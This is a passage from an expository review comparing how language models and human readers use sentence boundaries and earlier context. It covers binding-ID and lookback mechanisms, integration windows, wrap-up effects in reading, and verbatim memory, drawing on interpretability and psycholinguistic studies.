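Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is largest for positions in the middle of the list. The weights w₂ and w₃ also depend on the selected group's position. The researchers fitted the formula to the smallest Gemma model, using groups of three items such as a musician, a style and an instrument. They then scored how closely the formula's predictions matched the model's probabilities after new swaps, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

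| Version of the formula | Answer is the first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

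Removing the lexical mechanism has little effect when the answer is the first item, as in "Who has the map?", where that mechanism can't work. The exact-position version does worse than treating all groups as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one.

A vague position doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, because the mechanisms agree in ordinary text, although the swaps set them against each other. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, Gemma consistently gave the answer both selected. The risk of mistakes is higher in long texts. With 500 tokens of filler between groups, about 10,000 in all, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often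 miss facts in the middle of a long text.

### When a later sentence changes a fact

Suppose the text continues with "Then Ann and Bob swap." The vectors at "Bob" and "map" can't use this later sentence, so they still link the map to Bob, just as the vectors at "the deer" keep the abandoned reading of a garden-path sentence. The model has to add information at a later position to answer correctly.

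The model could write out the complete new state, with Ann's map and Bob's key, as soon as it has read about the swap. The end of that sentence would be a natural place for this. Or it could keep the old pairs and work out the effect of the swap only for the pair it needs. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) compares these possibilities for objects in boxes and rejects the complete update. It reports that the model makes a local change to the binding and then uses binding IDs to find the answer. If each change depends on the result of the previous one, a long series of swaps could require more layers than the model has.

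There is much less evidence about facts that change than about fixed facts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier work on the mechanisms in ordinary language tested only fixed facts. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) also gives each entity one fact that never changes. It warns that good recall under these conditions doesn't show that a model keeps a coherent picture of several entities, and proposes tests in which later text overwrites a value. A good test would also check that the model leaves the facts about other entities unchanged.

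In the belief stories, Bob normally doesn't know what is in Carla's cup, so the right answer about his belief is "unknown". Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced this change by swapping vectors between stories in which one character could observe the other and stories in which that character could not. In the 70-billion-parameter model, swapping the vectors of the sentences about who can observe whom changed the answer as expected in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31.

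In between, swapping either set of vectors alone didn't work, but swapping both did. A lookback would produce this pattern, because a pointer from one text doesn't match an address from another. The model therefore seems to keep the new information at the sentence that states it and combine it with the older facts later. The researchers swapped every token in these sentences, including the periods, so the results don't show whether the information was at a word or a period.

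### Swaps that would separate the two arrangements

In this example, the base text is "Ann has the key. Bob has the map. What does Bob have?" and the source text is the same except that it has "lamp" instead of "map". The swaps should happen in a middle layer, like the erasures in the Harry example.

| Vectors taken from the source | If the model reads the fact at the word | If it reads the fact at the period |
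|---|---|---|
| The object, with the period held at its original value | "lamp" | "map" |
| The period, with the object unchanged | "map" | "lamp" |
| Both | "lamp" | "lamp" |

The first swap must hold the period's vector fixed, because later layers could otherwise copy information from the new word into it. Swapping the vector at the question mark would not distinguish the two arrangements, since a pointer could lead to either a period or a word. The experiments at the last token therefore show how a model finds a fact, but not where the fact is stored.

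Feng and Steinhardt ran the equivalent of the first swap. They replaced the vectors at a country's name with those of another country and left all the other vectors in the text unchanged, including those at the period. LLaMA then gave the new country's capital, so in this task it read the country from the vectors at the name, not the period. Feng and Steinhardt didn't test the opposite case, in which only the period's vectors change.

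Feng and Steinhardt did find one task that works differently. They gave Tulu-13B, a model based on LLaMA, a prompt that listed two answer options on separate lines before a film review, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". In the source text, the letters were swapped. They copied the source's vectors only for the end of each line, which consisted of the last part of the option word and the whitespace after it. The model then used the source's letters almost every time. These tokens were identical in the two texts, so their vectors must have contained the letter from the beginning of the line. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It resembles storage at a boundary, but they copied the end of the word and the whitespace together, so either could have held the letter.

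None of the studies described here tests both arrangements in the same model on the same task. Chauhan and colleagues came close when they swapped both words and periods in RuleTaker problems. But after a word swap, later layers could still update the period, and the researchers didn't look for binding IDs or pointers.

The evidence for lookup also comes from larger models than the best evidence for periods. The smallest model in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the three mechanisms has 2 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as GPT-2 small. Feng and Steinhardt tested Pythia and LLaMA models of several sizes and found binding IDs only in the larger ones. Many smaller models can't do the belief task well enough for researchers to study how they do it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct answered 72% of questions correctly when neither character could observe the other, but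 only 31% when the story specified who could observe whom.

Lookup may therefore become more important as models grow. Consistent with this, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model barely responded to the period swap in RuleTaker. But the tasks were different, and these researchers did not test lookup in GPT-2 small, which did respond to the period swap.

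## How far back models and people draw on context

A model can retrieve a fact from any earlier sentence, as it does when a question asks who has the map, but ordinary text seldom requires this. The last few words usually determine most of what can come next. The integration window is the stretch of preceding text that measurably affects a prediction or an internal response. Neuroscientists have long measured such windows in the brain, so researchers can use them to compare models with people. A transformer can attend to all earlier text, so if its window is shorter, it must have learned this in training.

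### Comparing a short window with the full text

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, used only a model's predictions to measure how far back it draws on context, so they could give people the same test. The model predicted the next word from 100 words of an article, then predicted it again with only the last few words, the window, left intact. The researchers removed the words before the window, shuffled them, or replaced each one with a random word.

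Suppose an article about a lake continues: "The bridge was closed. After the storm the old ferry carried everyone across the". From all 100 words, the model might favour "lake". From the last six, it might favour "river". The loss from using only the window is the local-prediction deficit:

deficit(w, d) = JS(N, M)

Here w is the number of words in the window and d is the distance from the beginning of the sentence to the predicted word, which is 10 in the ferry example. N is the probability distribution over next words with the full text, and M is the distribution with the altered text. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average A:

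JS(N, M) = ½ Σ N(x) · log₂(N(x)/A(x)) + ½ Σ M(x) · log₂(M(x)/A(x)), summed over all words x

The deficit is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, if the probabilities are 80% for "lake" and 20% for "river" given the full text, and 40% and 60% given the window, the deficit is about 0.12.

Liu and Ding varied both w and d from 1 to 20 and used 1,000 articles for each pair of values. Each article appeared in its original form and three altered versions, making 1.6 million inputs for each model and language. They repeated everything with ten random seeds. They tested separate English and Chinese versions of GPT-2, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which handles both languages. No punctuation mark came between the beginning of the sentence and the predicted word.

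The average deficits form a matrix with a cell for each combination of w and d. In the row for a distance of 10 words, the deficit changes roughly like this:

| Window | What it contains | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 words | The last words of the sentence so far | High, but falling quickly |
| 4 to 9 words | More of the same sentence | Falling more slowly |
| About 10 words | The whole sentence so far | Drops sharply |
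| 11 to 20 words | The sentence and part of the text before it | Nearly level |

In the next row, for a distance of 11 words, the drop comes one word later. Across all rows, the drops form a diagonal.

### The drop at the sentence boundary

Apart from the drop, a power law described the deficits better than a straight line or an exponential curve in most cases:

D(w, d) = w^(−x₁) + d^(−x₂) + x₃

In a power law, the deficit shrinks by the same proportion with each doubling of the window, whereas in an exponential decay it does so with each additional word. If x₁ were 0.5, the first term would halve as the window grew from one word to four, and halve again at sixteen. Each distant word would therefore add little, but there would be no length after which distant words stopped mattering.

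Since longer windows always help, Liu and Ding had to separate the effect of the boundary from that of length. They subtracted the fitted curve from the measured deficits and compared the remainders on the two sides of the diagonal. Suppose the curve predicts 0.40 just before the boundary and 0.38 just after it, but the measured values are 0.43 and 0.33. The remainders are 0.03 and −0.05, so the boundary accounts for a drop of 0.08 beyond the drop expected from the extra word.

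Both models had a boundary effect in both languages, while an untrained GPT-2 had none. The effect was about as strong in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and with 1,000 words of text instead of 100. Model size therefore made little difference in this test, even though GPT-2 small depended on its periods much more than the DeepSeek and Gemma models did in the RuleTaker experiments.

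A window that crosses the boundary mainly gives the model a sign of where the current sentence begins. This would explain why the effect was stronger with shuffled or random words before the window than with nothing before it. The period separates the sentence from the nonsense before it, which isn't needed when the model receives only the window. The drop is not evidence that the period stores a summary of the previous sentence. The model never receives most of that sentence in the altered text, so the period's vector can't contain it.

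The nearly level part of the row is better evidence about content. After the boundary, adding words from the previous sentence changes the prediction little on average, so predictions rely mostly on the current sentence. But a few words, such as the answer to a question, can depend heavily on an earlier sentence without changing the average much.

### The same test with people

For the human version, Liu and Ding asked 100 participants to continue Chinese articles with one to six characters each. They used 50 articles, kept the distance at 10 words, and varied the window from 8 to 12 words. The earlier text was either intact or made of random words. They pooled the answers and compared how often each character began an answer in the two conditions.

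People showed a boundary effect too, but a weaker one than the models did. Their deficit also fell sharply one word early, at a window of nine words. Liu and Ding suggest that people can infer the boundary from the words they see. A reader who sees "the storm the old ferry carried everyone across the" can guess that a word like "After" is missing, and so knows roughly where the sentence began.

The human measurements are much less precise than the models' because a model gives a probability for every next word, while a person gives one answer. Each participant completed 50 tests, so there were about ten answers for each combination of article, window length and condition. If the researchers compared the answers article by article, the deficit would often be too high. When ten people with the full text and ten with the altered text happen to write entirely different first characters, the divergence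 is 1, even if the missing text made no difference. This error wouldn't create a drop at one particular window length, but it would make a difference of a single word less certain.

The test also measures what people use when they write a continuation, which may differ from what they remember. If the article stayed on the screen, participants could reread any part of it, and their shorter window would reflect which words were useful to them, as the models' window does.

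### Punctuation, meaning and commas

To find out how the models recognise a boundary, Liu and Ding changed the texts and repeated the measurements. In one version, they removed the last punctuation mark. In another, they replaced nouns and verbs with random words of the same kind, so that the sentences kept their grammar but lost their meaning. They also looked at boundaries inside sentences, where a comma comes before a conjunction such as "and" or "but".

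| Text | Boundary effect in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Last punctuation mark removed | Nearly gone |
| Meaningless sentences | Weaker, but still present |
| Comma and conjunction, Chinese | Clear in both models |
| Comma and conjunction, English | Weak in Qwen2.5, absent in GPT-2 |
| Conjunction without the comma | Weaker than with the comma, with some left in Qwen2.5 in Chinese |

Liu and Ding conclude that the models rely mainly on explicit marks, not on grammar or meaning. They attribute the difference between the languages to how writers use commas. In Chinese, a complete sentence typically follows a comma, so a comma is a better sign of a new unit than it is in English.

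The lack of an effect at English commas is consistent with the experiments in which Pythia-2.8b carried sentiment through them. A comma can pass information forward even if the words before it remain just as useful for prediction. The windowed test measures how much earlier text matters in total, so it doesn't show whether the information came from a word or through a punctuation mark.

People never received the meaningless sentences or the version without punctuation, so the idea that they rely less on punctuation than models do is based only on the drop at nine words. Giving new participants the same 50 articles without the final punctuation mark would test it directly. In other experiments, readers slowed down at the end of a sentence (the wrap-up effect), but less so when the period was missing, which suggests that punctuation matters to people too.

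### When the current sentence is not enough

A small average effect of earlier sentences doesn't show how many individual words depend on them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted such cases using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 7,000 tokens, including news, government reports and book chapters. To find the shortest stretch of recent text sufficient for each prediction, they gave the model the last 32 tokens and added more until it chose the right next token with a probability at least 20 percentage points above its second choice.

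Vakilian and colleagues found that the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough to predict the next token in 75% to 80% of cases. Because 96 tokens often span a few sentences, the model may still have used context from before the current sentence. The result also leaves out the hardest predictions, because the researchers kept only cases in which the model was right and confident with the full text. In one of their examples, the model predicts "friend" from a short context, which fits the sentence, but needs a longer context to predict "neighbour", the word in the text.

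They then asked how much text the model needed to reproduce the whole distribution, including the probabilities of words it didn't choose. They measured distance as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With a limit of 0.2, short contexts were still enough in most cases, though less often than before. With a limit of 0.1, which allows only a quarter of the divergence (0.01 instead of 0.04), many more cases needed nearly the entire text, especially in the shorter documents. Distant text therefore often leaves the most likely word unchanged but shifts the probabilities of the others.

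### How the window changes from layer to layer

The output combines the work of all layers, which may have different windows. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured them separately in GPT-2 small. They replaced one word in a 600-word text with another plausible word and recorded how much each number in the model's vectors changed at later positions. The window is the average size of this change at each distance Δ from the replaced word, divided by its size at the word itself. A mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted it best:

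θ(Δ) ≈ c · (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) · e^(−bΔ)

Here c is the power law's share, and a and b control how quickly each part declines. All three changed across the layers, which the study numbers from 1 to 12.

| | Earlier layer | Later layer | What the change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) | One word away, the exponential part is at 50% instead of 1% |
| a | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) | Nine words away, the power-law part is at 31% instead of 10% |
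| c | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) | The slowly declining part has more weight |

A word's influence therefore lasts longer in later layers. In the last layer, the power-law part contributes about 20 times as much to the total window as the exponential part because it declines so slowly. In an untrained GPT-2, replacing a word had the same effect at every distance except at the word itself. The power law may come from language, since Skrill and Norman-Haignere cite a 2016 study by Lin and Tegmark in which the statistical dependence between English words also declined as a power of the distance between them.

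*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, an informal forum post, describes six first-layer heads that could contribute to the early windows. These heads attend to earlier tokens with weights that decline exponentially over about 50 tokens. Together they produce something close to an unordered list of recent words, regardless of where a sentence began.

**From fixed windows to sentences**

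Skrill and Norman-Haignere also tested whether the window depends on sentence boundaries. They gave GPT-2 five consecutive 12-word sentences, replaced individual words, and compared the resulting changes at equal distances. Suppose they replace word 12, the last of the first sentence, and measure the change at word 15. Then they replace word 13, the first of the second sentence, and measure the change at word 16. Both distances are three words, but only the first crosses a sentence boundary. If only distance mattered, the two changes would be equal on average.

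In layer 1, a word affected its own sentence and the next one almost equally, with a median difference of 0.003. By layer 12, the difference had risen to 0.074, with the larger effect on the word's own sentence. Early layers have windows of fixed length, and later layers adjust them to the sentence. The researchers found the same change across layers in LLaMA and in RoBERTa, a model that reads in both directions, and with sentences of 8 and 36 words. Boundaries between paragraphs had no larger effect than those between sentences, but ChatGPT had written the paragraphs and didn't always change the topic between them.

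The texts in these experiments had no punctuation or capital letters, so GPT-2 must have recognised the boundaries from the words. This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-2's boundary effect nearly disappears without punctuation. The difference may be partly because the five sentences came from unrelated texts, which makes the boundaries easy to notice. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present in sentences from natural paragraphs.

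The two tests also measure different things. The windowed test shows a sharp drop only when one particular addition to the window helps a great deal. A punctuation mark can help this much by showing where the sentence begins. Without the mark, the same step adds only an ordinary word. The model could still gradually infer that a new sentence has begun and reduce the influence of the old one, and the word replacements detect that reduction. If so, the models can organise text by sentence without punctuation, but punctuation gives them an immediate and reliable sign of the boundary.

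### Windows in the human brain

Neuroscientists measure a brain area's window by how far back a sound or word can still affect its response. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* describes an experiment in which participants heard a story either in its original order or with its words, sentences or paragraphs scrambled. Reordering the sentences should change the response of an area that follows the plot, but not of one that follows only single sentences. The areas sensitive to the order of paragraphs lay outside the brain's core language network. People therefore seem to connect sentences into a story largely outside the areas that process the sentences themselves, whereas a transformer does both in the same stack of layers.

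The brain may also update its longer-term context at intervals instead of with every word. In *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict the next word of a story at five time scales and compared their predictions with brain scans of listeners. Networks that updated their context at event boundaries matched activity across a hierarchy of brain areas, while networks that updated it continuously matched activity only at short time scales. In *Hierarchical linguistic predictions*, which makes the same comparison for words and sentences, a model that updated at sentence boundaries fitted the brain data better than one that updated continuously.

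This resembles a sentence summary, because the higher level receives new information when a sentence ends. But these studies compare whole models of updating, and a good fit doesn't show what the brain stores at that point. Researchers can't replace the brain's record of one sentence with that of another, as they do with a language model's vector at a period.

*Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* used a language model's vectors to predict people's brain activity during conversation, and varied how much of the conversation the model received. Averaged over the cortex, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as the context grew. The brain may no longer hold the older words in the detailed form that the model uses. Or the vectors may contain less about the current words when the model has more text to draw on, so the result alone doesn't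 establish how people store what was said earlier.

How far back people draw on context may depend on time as well as language. *How Low-Frequency Neural Activity Structures Language in Time* (Henke, Maess and Meyer, 2026) starts from the proposal that people integrate what they hear within two to three seconds, which limits how many words they can group together. A transformer has no such time limit, because how fast text arrives doesn't affect its computation.

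### Giving a model a more human memory

A transformer keeps access to every earlier token in its context window. People, however, retain little of the exact wording of earlier sentences, according to *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, a study that compares language models with the brain. A model may make little use of a sentence for thousands of words and then quote it exactly. A listener has only what they remember of the sentence, though a reader can look back at the page. So even when models and people draw on similar spans of context for ordinary prediction, the earlier text still available to them can differ greatly.

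If this difference matters for reading, models with a limited memory should predict human reading times better. Researchers test this with surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, so researchers measure how much a model's surprisal improves a statistical prediction of reading times.

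Early results supported the idea. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), models with access to fewer preceding words matched human reading better. In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024), a gentler limit also improved the fit. It lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token. If the score drops by 0.5 per token, the weight of a token ten positions back, relative to the current token's, falls to less than 1% of what it would otherwise be. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that a fading memory helped transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times.

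*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several limits on models' use of earlier words under the same conditions. The researchers trained small transformers, with two or four layers, on three collections of text and tested them on six sets of reading times. Some limits depended on distance, and others on the words in between, because psychologists have found that similar words can interfere with remembering an earlier one. The limits based on intervening words fit the reading times best, but none was significantly better than an ordinary transformer.

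One of these limits, the forgetting gate, could in principle end the context window at a sentence boundary. It gives each token a number f between 0 and 1. When the model attends to an earlier token, the gate adds the logarithms of f for the tokens in between to the attention score. If training gave periods an f of 0.1 and other tokens an f close to 1, each period would cut the relative weight of everything before it to a tenth. The model would then lose access to earlier text mostly at sentence boundaries, rather than at a steady rate with each word.

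The comparison by Bu and colleagues wasn't designed to detect a benefit at sentence boundaries. They excluded reading times for the first and last words of sentences, where a memory organised by sentences should make the most difference.

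## What happens at the end of a sentence in readers and in models

People tend to read the last word of a sentence unusually slowly, which is called the wrap-up effect. Researchers often discard reading times for that word for this reason, as Bu and colleagues did. Readers seem to do extra work there, but psychologists disagree about what that work is. If it includes storing the sentence's meaning, the period might play a similar role for people and for language models.

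### Slower reading at the last word

Just and Carpenter reported the effect in 1980. They recorded how long readers' eyes rested on each word of texts of about 150 words, and related these times to properties such as the word's frequency, its number of syllables and whether it ended a sentence. In their view, the end of a sentence is a good place to relate its parts, because reaching the end often clears up ambiguities. Kliegl et al. (1982) objected that the analysis mixed perceptual factors with linguistic ones. A long word, for example, may take longer to read wherever it appears.

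In a 1989 experiment by Rayner and colleagues, people looked at the same word for longer when it ended a clause than when it didn't, so the word alone can't explain the extra time.

*The development of wrap-up processes in text reading* (Tiffin-Richards and Schroeder, 2018) describes one account in which readers keep the words of a sentence in a temporary buffer. At the end of the sentence, they build a more durable representation of the text and clear the buffer. This resembles a language model that collects a summary of the sentence at the period. But readers can't be leaving all of this work until the end, because they slow down immediately at a word that makes no sense.

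Another account ties the slowing to punctuation and to the intonation that readers imagine. Hirotani, Frazier and Rayner (2006), in *Punctuation and intonation effects on clause and sentence wrap-up*, found that a comma at the end of a clause made people spend longer there but read the whole sentence faster. They also found slowing after phrases that need little integration, such as "John" in "John, go to the library for me". The slowing didn't increase with sentence length.

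In *Investigating the causes of wrap-up effects*, Warren, White and Reichle (2009) used eye tracking to test both how much integration a word required and whether it ended a sentence, ended a clause with a comma, or had no comma after it. If readers save up integration for the boundary, difficult integration should slow them more there than at a word with no comma after it. Integration difficulty and punctuation both affected reading, but neither changed the size of the other's effect on any measure. Warren and colleagues concluded that the traditional explanation of wrap-up effects is incomplete.

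The slowing may also depend on the writing system. In *No wrap-up effect in Chinese reading* (2025), readers of Mandarin processed sentence-final words at least as quickly as words in the middle of a sentence. *Reverse wrap-up effects by reading scenario, boundary salience, and word position* also reports a reversed effect in natural Chinese reading. Chinese readers also have to integrate sentences, and their sentences also end with a punctuation mark, so neither account fully explains these results. Since Chinese has no spaces between words, the mark may make the last word easier to pick out.

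### The effect of surprising words earlier in the sentence

If readers use the boundary to deal with problems they have postponed, they should slow down more after a sentence that contained difficult words. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens*, tested this on several collections of English reading times. Some came from eye tracking and others from self-paced reading, in which people reveal a text one word at a time. The researchers used language models to calculate the surprisal s of each word, then combined the values for the text up to the boundary:

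INF(k) = Σ s(wₜ)ᵏ, summed over the words t = 1 to T

With k = 0, this sum is the number of words, and with k = 1, it is the total surprisal. With k above 1, a few very surprising words count for more than many mildly surprising ones. For example, four words with surprisals of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same total as four with 1, 1, 1 and 9, but with k = 2, the first set gives 36 and the second gives 84.

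The researchers first predicted reading times from the length, frequency and surprisal of the current and previous words. Adding INF often improved the predictions for words that ended a clause or sentence, but helped much less for words in the middle. Reading times were longer when INF was higher. Surprisal usually predicted this slowing better than the number of words did, and values of k above 1 often predicted it slightly better than k = 1, though the difference was often within the margin of error. The effect was clearer in eye tracking than in self-paced reading, and clearest in the time people spent going back to earlier words.

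| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers integrate the clause at its end | Complexity slows readers more at a boundary than elsewhere | Warren and colleagues found no such difference |
| Readers return to problems they had postponed | Readers slow down more after surprising words | Meister and colleagues found this in many of their comparisons |
| Readers pause at punctuation | The pause is about the same whatever came before | Hirotani and colleagues found no effect of sentence length, but Meister and colleagues found an effect of surprisal |

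These explanations can each be partly right. A reader might pause briefly at every period and go back only when something earlier was unclear. Meister and colleagues don't claim that surprising words cause the slowing, because such words may be more common in sentences that are hard for other reasons.

In the self-paced data, they also found that their basic model's errors leaned towards lower values when they fitted it to words that don't end a clause and applied it to words that do. If the errors are actual minus predicted reading times, as is usual, people often read the final words faster than the model predicted. Some of the apparent slowing at the ends of clauses in self-paced reading may therefore come from the length, rarity or unpredictability of the words there.

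### Reading times and Qwen3-4B on the same stories

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) compares people and the language model Qwen3-4B on the same English stories. The human reading times came from a self-paced reading collection that Meister and colleagues had also used. The model has 4 billion parameters and received each story as one continuous text.

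They described the demands of each word with three measures:

- Memory cost is the number of grammatical links that are still open after the word. In "The captain helped the baker", two links are open after the second "the", and none after "baker".
- Integration cost applies to the links that the word completes. It increases with the number of nouns and verbs in between.
- Semantic mismatch is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the average vector of the four words before it. These vectors come from a fixed table, so they don't change with the sentence.

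After adjusting for the time spent on the previous word, He and colleagues found that reading times rose towards the end of a sentence, peaked at the last word and fell immediately afterwards. Integration cost and semantic mismatch also peaked at the last word, while memory cost declined. The decline is partly a result of the method, which treats each sentence separately, so no link can remain open at its end.

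For the model, they measured surprisal and five properties of its vectors:

| Measure | Meaning | Change at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | How unexpected the word is | Peaks at the first word of the next sentence |
| Cosine update | How much the vector's direction differs from the previous word's | Peaks at the first word of the next sentence |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | In how many independent directions similar vectors vary | Peaks at the last word |
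| Trajectory curvature | How sharply the path from word to word turns | Rises just before the last word and is lowest there |
| Layer curvature | How sharply one word's vector changes course between layers | Falls at the last word |
| Length-to-chord ratio | How indirect the vector's whole path through the layers is | Falls at the last word |

Local dimensionality depends on how closely a vector's neighbours are packed. The second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest if points are spread along a line, but only 7% farther away if they fill ten dimensions. The researchers estimated local dimensionality from such ratios among the 100 nearest word vectors in the same story.

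To calculate trajectory curvature, they compared the step into a word with the step out of it:

curvature = 1 − cos(hₜ − hₜ₋₁, hₜ₊₁ − hₜ)

Here hₜ is the last-layer vector at word t. The result is 0 if the path continues straight, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. Layer curvature applies the same idea to how a single word's vector changes from layer to layer. The length-to-chord ratio is the length of the whole path through the layers divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 north is 7 units long but ends 5 units from its start, so its ratio is 1.4.

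He and colleagues suggest that grammar and context leave fewer possible interpretations as a sentence nears its end, so the layers can transform the last word more directly. The vector changes more when the next sentence starts than it does at the end of the current one.

### How much the boundary itself explains

The last word of a sentence might be special only because it tends to complete long links and introduce new information. To check this, He and colleagues predicted each outcome from the three measures of demand, the word's position and the story. They then added a variable for whether the word ended a sentence, and compared the two versions by their AIC:

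AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the data)

A lower AIC is better. An extra variable adds 2 points to the AIC, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including. Including boundary status improved the fit greatly for reading time, local dimensionality and the three measures of straightness, but only a little for surprisal and cosine update.

The researchers think this is because surprisal depends mostly on the meanings of words. Semantic mismatch was its strongest predictor, so including the sentence boundary added little. A model may also process the end of a sentence differently even if the last word is no harder to predict.

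A simpler explanation is the timing of the measures. The boundary variable marks only the last word of a sentence, but surprisal and cosine update, the two outcomes for which it helped little, peak on the first word of the next sentence. Adding a second variable for that word would show how much of the contrast comes from marking only the last word.

The reading-time comparison leaves out word length and frequency, which Meister and colleagues included. If sentences tend to end in longer or rarer words, the measured boundary effect will include the effects of length and frequency. He and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary effects may reflect properties they didn't measure.

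When a word consisted of several tokens, He and colleagues averaged their vectors, and they counted an attached punctuation mark as part of the word. The vector for "baker." is therefore an average of the vectors for "baker" and the period. The vector at "baker" alone can't reflect the period, because the model has no access to the period when it computes that vector.

Averaging can also make the path look straighter. If the vectors for the last word, its period and the words on either side all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the curvature is 1.5 with the word's own vector and 1.33 with the average of the word and period, because the average is shorter and lies closer to the middle of the path. Real vectors are not arranged so neatly, and averaging also affects words with commas and words that the tokenizer splits. But nearly every sentence ends in a punctuation mark,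 and most other words have none. Measuring the word and the period separately would show which of them changes.

Trajectory curvature also uses the first word of the next sentence, so it doesn't measure only the model's state at the end of a sentence. The two measures of a word's path through the layers don't have this problem.

Because the researchers only observed existing sentences, the results can't show that reaching a boundary causes the slowing or the changes in the vectors. The results also come from a single model and written English stories, so they may not hold for other models or kinds of text.

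### Memory for exact wording and for meaning

If people clear a buffer at the end of a sentence, they should soon lose its exact wording. In a 1967 experiment, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes affected the meaning, while others affected only the form, such as turning "He sent a letter" into "A letter was sent". People noticed both kinds if the test came immediately. After 80 more syllables, roughly 50 to 60 English words, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of form.

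The later text adds both time and sentence boundaries, so this result doesn't show that the boundary itself matters. In 1971, Jarvella separated the two by interrupting listeners and asking them to repeat what they had just heard. They recalled a clause much better when it belonged to the sentence still in progress than when the same words ended the previous one. But people don't forget the wording of a finished clause at once. In *Immediate memory for words from main and subordinate clauses*, people usually recognised words from a subordinate clause faster than words from the main clause, even when the subordinate clause came first.

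A transformer doesn't have to lose wording in this way. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested this with short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. If a model has access to the first list, the nouns should be less surprising the second time:

repeat surprisal = (mean surprisal in the second list / mean surprisal in the first list) × 100

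The table gives the medians for lists of ten unrelated nouns. They exclude the first noun of each list, since a model can't know that the list is about to repeat. GPT-2 here is the small version, and the other model has the same design but was trained on much less text.

| Second list | GPT-2 | Transformer trained on less text |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, different order | 58% | 92% |
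| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

If a noun had a surprisal of 12 the first time, 2% of that is 0.24, which means GPT-2 gave the right noun a probability of about 85%. With reordered lists, GPT-2 predicted the old order, and no memory could have predicted the new one, so the 58% isn't a sign of forgetting.

Putting up to 435 tokens between the lists made little difference to GPT-2's recall. That text contained many complete sentences, so the end of a sentence didn't erase the wording of earlier text. The same model failed on logic problems when Chauhan and colleagues erased the information it held at periods, so it can apparently use information at periods for one task and the original words for another.

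The ability to recall a repeated list depends on training and attention. A transformer with random parameters showed no benefit from the repetition. When the researchers shuffled the parameters that determine GPT-2's attention, repeat surprisal for related nouns rose from 3% to 90%, and the order of the list no longer mattered. Attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it could produce this recall without a summary of the list.

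Armeni and colleagues also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that has to carry everything it keeps in a fixed-size state. With 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal fell by only about 5% on the second list, and only when the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. The LSTM predicted ordinary text about as well as the transformer trained on the same data, so a model doesn't need exact recall to predict text that well.

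The results for people and models are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. The listeners judged sentences from connected passages, while the models predicted lists of nouns after a cue that the list would be repeated. A closer comparison would give a model the passages from the 1967 experiment, then test whether it assigns a higher probability to the original sentence than to the version with only its form changed.

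### Whether people disregard punctuation

In Liu and Ding's experiments, models lost most of their boundary effect when the last punctuation mark was missing, while people seemed to infer the boundary partly from the words. Punctuation still affects people, however. In reading experiments, commas changed how long people spent at the end of a clause and how fast they read the whole sentence, and Warren and colleagues found an effect of punctuation regardless of complexity. Another eye-tracking study compared unmarked boundaries with commas and periods, and found that readers responded to punctuation mainly by rereading earlier text, with less proficient readers doing so more.

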